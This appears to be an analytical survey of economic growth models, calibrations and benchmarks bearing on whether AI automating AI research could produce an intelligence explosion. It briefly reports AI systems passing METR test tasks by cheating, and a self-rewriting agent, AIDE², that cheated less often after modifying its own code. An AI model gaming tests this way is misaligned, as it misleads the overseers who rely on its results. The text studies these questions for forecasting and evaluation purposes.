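Charles Jones, who proposed the 1995 equation, expects the tasks that AI cannot do to hold growth back for a long time. He calls these tasks weak links. In 1986, for example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a hugely complex machine. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

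Research also has weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never automated another task, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports the idea behind Tadepalli's capability condition, since making machines better at the same tasks would have achieved little without extending them to new ones. The figure is rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. It also falls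 to 57 per cent with a lower σ of 0.1.

They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in research and ordinary production, with σ set to 0.3. If machines improve at their historical rate, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

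Long-run growth depends on whether people keep some tasks for ever. If 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do everything after some date, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, as in Tadepalli's model, either outcome is possible. But in the simulation with historical rates, all three paths look the same for about 75 years, so data from the early stages of automation would be little help in telling which path the economy was on.

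The replies to Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links limit growth but dispute how long they will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

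Results for a whole economy may apply only partly to AI research. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten, but an AI company doesn't need any of these done to develop its next model. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three can differ between fields such as software and cancer drugs. AI research happens largely on computers, so the share of its tasks left to people could shrink much faster than in the economy as a whole.

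A laboratory can also adopt a new method for a task instead of automating the existing one. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. An AI company might similarly replace a senior researcher's judgement about which idea to test with thousands of cheap trials. But it would then need more chips, which may be just as scarce as that judgement.

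### The apple-picking model

In task models, once AI can do a task, it does that task in every later project. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) instead assume that each improvement can be found only once. They compare AI research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

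Let h be the share of apples within AI's reach. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and AI, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples, the share of apples left is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Both people and AI pick the low apples, but only people pick the high ones. Suppose AI can reach 40 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, finds them five times as fast as people do. With r_H set to one, the shares picked are as follows.

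| Amount spent | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% |

AI starts faster, but people soon overtake it. The plan that takes the least effort is to use AI for about the first 0.2 units, by which point it has found a quarter of all the apples, and then switch to people. After the switch, each further unit of human effort removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as it would have without AI. The new system has produced a jump in progress without permanently speeding progress up. Running the same system again wouldn't produce a second jump, because the low apples are already gone. Another jump would require a system that can reach higher apples.

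Some evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. Cunningham and Shetty cite a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human invention, a new method for adjusting the language model's parameters, cut the time by 21 per cent. Two of the improvements that AI systems helped to find saved about 1 per cent each. In another project, an AI agent tried about 700 changes over two days, kept about 20 and cut training time by 11 per cent. These results show what one generation of AI could do, but the growth model's long-run prediction depends on how much more each new generation can do.

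Cunningham and Shetty therefore add a feedback loop in which the apples that AI and people pick make the next AI taller. Progress by AI alone is self-sustaining if

(density of apples at AI's current height) × (gain in height per apple) > 1

Suppose each extra unit of height exposes enough new improvements to make the next generation 1.2 units taller. The successive gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, growing each time. If each unit produces only 0.8, the gains shrink and total five units. If we measure height by time horizon, the gains grow only if each doubling leads to more than one doubling in the next generation.

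The condition can hold at one height and fail at another, because easy improvements may be more plentiful on some branches than on others. AI could then move quickly through one part of the tree and stop below a gap that people can still reach across. A deep discovery might also bring new apples within AI's reach. The model leaves out this possibility, which Cunningham and Shetty give as one reason why actual progress may look smoother than a series of jumps. It also leaves out AI that helps people pick faster. Tadepalli notes that the model also assumes plentiful AI labour. It therefore has a condition resembling the one for capability but none for efficiency, and could predict acceleration in a laboratory that lacked the chips to achieve it.

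### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for when a growth spurt will end. Suppose a training run needs both data handling and calculation, and AI can improve only the calculation, which initially uses 95 per cent of the computing power. At first, making the calculation 1 per cent more efficient makes the whole run 0.95 per cent more efficient. As the calculation becomes more efficient, it uses a smaller share of the computing power, so further improvements matter less.

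Suppose the speed of improvement in calculation has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to calculation's own efficiency and 0.8 with respect to the efficiency of the whole run. The total elasticity at the start is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.26. Subtracting 0.05, the rate at which calculation's influence is falling, gives 1.21. This is well above one, so the efficiency of the whole run accelerates.

Once the calculation is 3.8 times as efficient, it uses only 83 per cent of the computing power. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.83 − 0.17, or 1.0, and the acceleration ends. By then the whole run is 3.3 times as efficient as at the start. It keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and without progress in data handling it can never exceed 20 times its starting efficiency.

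One spurt of progress can follow another if AI learns to improve whichever part of research has become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. Testing a new architecture may require a large, expensive training run. If AI can't make those tests cheaper or choose them better, a laboratory may speed up while it works on problems that are cheap to check, then slow to the pace of its large experiments.

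## Fitting the threshold to data on AI progress

Growth theory gives conditions for acceleration but not the values that go into them, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Since 2025 several groups have estimated these values from data on past AI progress. People did most of the research behind that progress, so every estimate depends on some assumption about how AI systems would compare with human researchers.

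### Returns to software research

Progress at a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above one. Researchers can estimate r before such a laboratory exists. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, whether by running more copies of a model or by running a better model.

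Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 doublings |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 doublings |
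| 1 | 1 | 12 doublings |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | diverges after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | diverges after 3.4 months |

With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to how much leading AI systems improved each year in the early 2020s from software and hardware combined.

The most relevant data came from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this trend with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r to be 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

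From this evidence Forethought judged that r for AI software was probably between 1 and 4. It then lowered this estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not. The threshold of 1, which was at the bottom of the original range, is in the middle of the corrected one.

Later estimates of r are similar. Tadepalli lists central values of 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models, both from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

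Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. Most of the data also measure the efficiency of training models rather than of running them.

### Whether extra thinking can replace experiments

The right correction for a fixed supply of chips depends on what AI researchers would do when computing power runs short. They might plan experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, or they might produce ideas faster than the chips can test them. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power measures how easily labour can replace computing power, so it would be higher in the first case. It is separate from the σ of the previous section, which measured substitution between tasks.

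Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for acceleration depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above one, a fully automated laboratory accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as before. If it is below one, research output eventually stops responding to extra AI labour, and acceleration requires β to be negative. A negative β means that ideas get easier to find, and a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

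Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from what AI companies buy. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts its spending when relative prices change, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering wages, headcount, chip rental prices and training runs. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour replaces computing power easily. A second version measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour can't replace experiments at all.

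The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying six times as much computing power per researcher. Its spending on chips per researcher triples, so chips seem to be replacing labour. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown sixfold. The company can then run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, and each one costs three times as much. If it keeps running that many despite the higher price, that suggests it can't do without them.

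The estimate near zero has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the true one was constant, but companies have not published the figures needed to check whether it was.

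The basic estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in a large model. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas, using little compute for each. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but it is unclear whether this will keep working as the largest runs grow.

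### How fast algorithms improve

Some of the most valuable improvements of the past decade looked modest in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer that language models use today, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, the total gain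 at small scale stayed below 100 times.

Much of the missing progress appears as models grow. When Gundlach and colleagues set a more demanding performance target, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolate that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of the large training runs of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

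If an improvement is worth more at larger scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use only some of their parameters at a time, each trained with more computing power than the last. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as that baseline.

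Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year. The table shows why the differences matter for the threshold. Its last column divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that effort triples every year. For example, tenfold growth in efficiency gives ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
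|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 0.68 |
| Initial training, from a comparison of past models | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates cover different periods, so these values of r are rough. But the uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone is enough to put r well below or well above one.

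Progress outside language models has varied even more. Forethought reports that the computing power needed to train a system to play Go at a given level halved every four months for a while, compared with every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. In a broad survey of algorithms, nearly half of the types examined had barely improved over several decades.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

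An estimate of r describes a laboratory that AI already runs. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the work. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration if

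(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1

For the return to research they use 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year. A comparison of past models gives about 6.5 points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of training computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help just as much. The condition becomes

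gain in research effort per point > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

If algorithmic efficiency triples, capability rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort, which requires effort to grow by about 15 per cent per point.

For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The gain per point is therefore

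ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort nearly 12-fold instead of fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and most of its inputs are weak. They think the fourfold figure, which comes from people's impressions of their own work, is very likely too high. It was also reported for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share reflects what staff contribute, and AI made them four times as productive without speeding up experiments, total research effort would rise only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per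 point.

Other uncertainties could push the result over the threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15 to 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent observed. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, the required gain rises to about 42 per cent. The figure of 6.5 points would also be wrong if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, algorithms and computing power do not contribute in the same way.

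The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points probably brought larger gains than the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since early language models were almost no help to researchers.

Their paper describes another way to estimate the gain without surveys. Older studies suggest that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If companies spend efficiently, the effect of extra AI researchers on total research effort equals the AI researchers' share of the research budget. Multiplying the two numbers gives the gain per point. At 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15 per cent, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data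 on what companies spend.

### From time horizons to automated tasks

Tadepalli uses trends in AI progress to test whether the efficiency return and the capability return, described in the previous section, both exceed one.

The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale. The most relevant measure of efficiency is the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score. Among openly available models, this fell about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli gives that estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is 0.92 on the same scale, so the return is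 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Measuring the capability return is harder, because nobody outside the companies has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers the automated share from AI systems' time horizons, assuming that a task's length is the only measure of its difficulty. Under this assumption, a system with an eight-hour horizon can do every task that takes a skilled person up to eight hours, and none that takes longer. The automated share is the proportion of all working hours that people spend on tasks within the horizon.

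Tadepalli converts a longer horizon into a larger share of work automated by assuming that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the proportion of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimated k at 1.31, using the times METR recorded for skilled people doing 96 software and research tasks, so each doubling automates about 60 per cent of what is left.

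In this sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the working time. Starting from that share, the rule gives the following figures.

| Time horizon | Work left to people |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 12% |
| 32 hours | 5% |
| 64 hours | 2% |

The fit is approximate, since the true figure at eight hours is 37 per cent. The table also describes test tasks, and the mix of tasks in a real laboratory may be quite different. Tadepalli's calculation depends only on the rate at which the human share shrinks.

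Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. Part of this came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion could not rely on, so Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of it to software. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding. At this rate, better software alone would automate about 69 per cent of the remaining human work every year.

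Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each of which drew every input at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. The central estimates are not always in the middle of those ranges, which is why the median capability return in the simulations is only 2.01. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where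 efficiency improves most slowly, but occurs 85 per cent of the time in the fastest fifth.

The efficiency return can easily cross the threshold. Counting the computing power for experiments as part of research effort raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the return to 0.80. Without this change, Tadepalli's model leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

The capability return has a larger margin for error, but it rests on little data. Only 15 tasks in the sample took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, k drops to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead has almost the same effect. With both changes, the return is about 0.5.

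### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues find a loop well below the threshold, while both of Tadepalli's central estimates are above it. Their results differ because they disagree about how strongly better AI raises research effort, even though they start from almost the same return to research (1 in one case, 1.07 in the other).

Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect when people still did much of the work, and it was 0.56 by their figures. Tadepalli's conditions apply later, when AI does nearly all the tasks. If the remaining human tasks then disappear fast enough, research effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of AI labour, so the effect is 1.

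Both results could therefore be right, because a laboratory can have a weak loop in 2026 and still be on a path to self-sustaining acceleration, just as one of the laboratories in the previous section slowed slightly before it sped up. But Tadepalli's result holds only if recent trends continue through tasks much longer than any in the data. The result from Cunningham and colleagues does not depend on those trends, though it could go out of date with the next few models.

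### What past data cannot separate

For more than a decade, AI companies have increased their research staff and computing power together. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Because neither has grown for long while the other stayed fixed, the data cannot show how much progress would have happened on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing power may explain most of the progress that earlier studies attributed to the passage of time.

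Past growth rates also give the ratio of λ to β, but not either number separately. This ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Suppose an automated laboratory's software initially improves by 100 per cent a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and the software reaches infinity in ten years under Jones's equation. Halving both numbers leaves r at 1.2 but doubles the time to twenty years.

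None of the calibrations gives a critical value for α, the automated share. Estimates of r assume that automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop without considering how many tasks AI does. In Tadepalli's model, the speed of automation matters more than its level.

AI companies could settle some of these questions by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if AI labour replaced people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

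## Tests of AI on research tasks

Outsiders have to use samples of research tasks to estimate how much of AI research is automated. As of late 2026, AI outperforms skilled people on many tasks that a computer can score. It does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, and a self-sustaining loop may depend on those tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test measures the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

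1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 4 hours and another needs 9, the task counts as 6 hours long. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 attempts in all.
3. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating and correct their scores.
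4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The AI then completes 8-hour tasks two thirds of the time, and its chance of completing five of them in a row is only 13 per cent. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

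Failures also cluster on particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a research loop needs a task that an AI always fails, running more copies of that AI will not close the loop.

The task times come from people who are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task sooner. But an AI with a short horizon can still do a long job that splits into short pieces. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

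### Faster doubling and too few long tasks

In 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold rise each year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more recent doubling time of about four months, or eightfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update shortened the doubling time to about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

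| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | About a working week |

Doubling the time a task takes a human makes it much harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. In the table, the horizon rose 22-fold in the year from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 and eightfold in the next year, to Opus 4.6. The second rise was smaller but probably reflects a larger gain in ability, because most of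 the first was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. The part of the first rise above 30 minutes was only threefold.

Estimates of individual models' horizons have become very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guessed. Cotra also calls the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. The task length at which such a model succeeds half the time is then at or beyond the longest tasks, and METR can estimate it only by extending the fitted curve. METR therefore gave only a lower limit for Mythos Preview and warned that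 the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Adding longer tasks to benchmarks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that collecting two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If AI time horizons double every four months and task lengths have to keep pace, that cost rises eightfold a year.

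METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

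The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

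This supports one part of Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return, because that estimate uses the horizon's growth rate, not its level. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the hard tasks are rated as shorter than they should be, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one.

### Optimisation and whole research projects

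Some tests are closer to AI research itself. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

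Mythos Preview is far better than people at this step, but it would not make a laboratory's own training runs 52 times as fast. A gain that large is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2 per cent of the speed it could reach. Companies have already tuned the code for their largest runs, which leaves much less room for improvement of this kind.

METR uses a related task called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, named after the public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on this one. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

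An open-ended task like this has no fixed length, so a time horizon does not suit it well, but money can be used as a measure instead. A July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes* covers ways to track how an agent's performance changes with spending and how it compares with people's. A natural measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget up to which AI gets further than people would for the same money. In the apple-picking example given earlier, this horizon is about 0.44 units of spending, at which people and AI would each pick about 36 per cent of the apples. Real agents can run out of ideas too, as they did in the training experiment described earlier. A better agent would keep finding improvements for longer and so have a longer expenditure horizon.

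OpenAI combines several research tests into a self-improvement index. The tests include debugging research systems, tuning low-level chip code and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July 2026, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full task list, the weights or the formula that combines them, so the score cannot be treated as a pass rate or as a measure of the automated share. The 16-point rise might reflect a large gain on one kind of task or a small gain on all of them.

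Other tests cover larger parts of a research project. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper when given the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and close to 100 per cent fifteen months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents carried out a research project on their own, from hypotheses to results. They studied whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where zero means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or about $22 an hour.

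The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so someone still had to check whether a high score on the test problem meant an improvement the company could use.

### Choosing what to do next

Research also requires choices that are hard to score, such as which experiment to run next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these choices, using records of its own researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems like finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Each model saw only what had happened up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better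 choice.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could easily move either figure by about eight percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The larger problem is that Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Suppose that such decisions make up a tenth of all research decisions, and that the model has the better idea in 64 per cent of them, as in the test, but in only 30 per cent of the rest. It would then have the better idea in about 33 per cent of decisions overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses it to track models over time.

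METR's November update also includes tests of judgement. In one, AI models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". In another test, models score philosophical arguments, which they still do worse than people. Judgement therefore seems to be improving, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

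In a more practical test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a model and the code around it, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. Some agents can rewrite this code and run on the new version. An agent called AIDE² did so for eight days without human help and produced seven successive improved versions. Huxiu reports that the improvements carried over to tasks the agent had not seen, and that the agent cheated less often.

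The loop accelerates only if the improved agent is better at making further improvements. A series of better versions does not establish this, because each gain could be smaller than the last. Researchers could test for acceleration by having the original agent and the improved one each work on the same third agent, with equal budgets, and comparing how much each improves it. Nobody has shown that the later versions of AIDE² would win such a comparison. Huxiu's survey calls this kind of gain "ignition" and finds no sufficient public evidence of it in any system up to September 2026.

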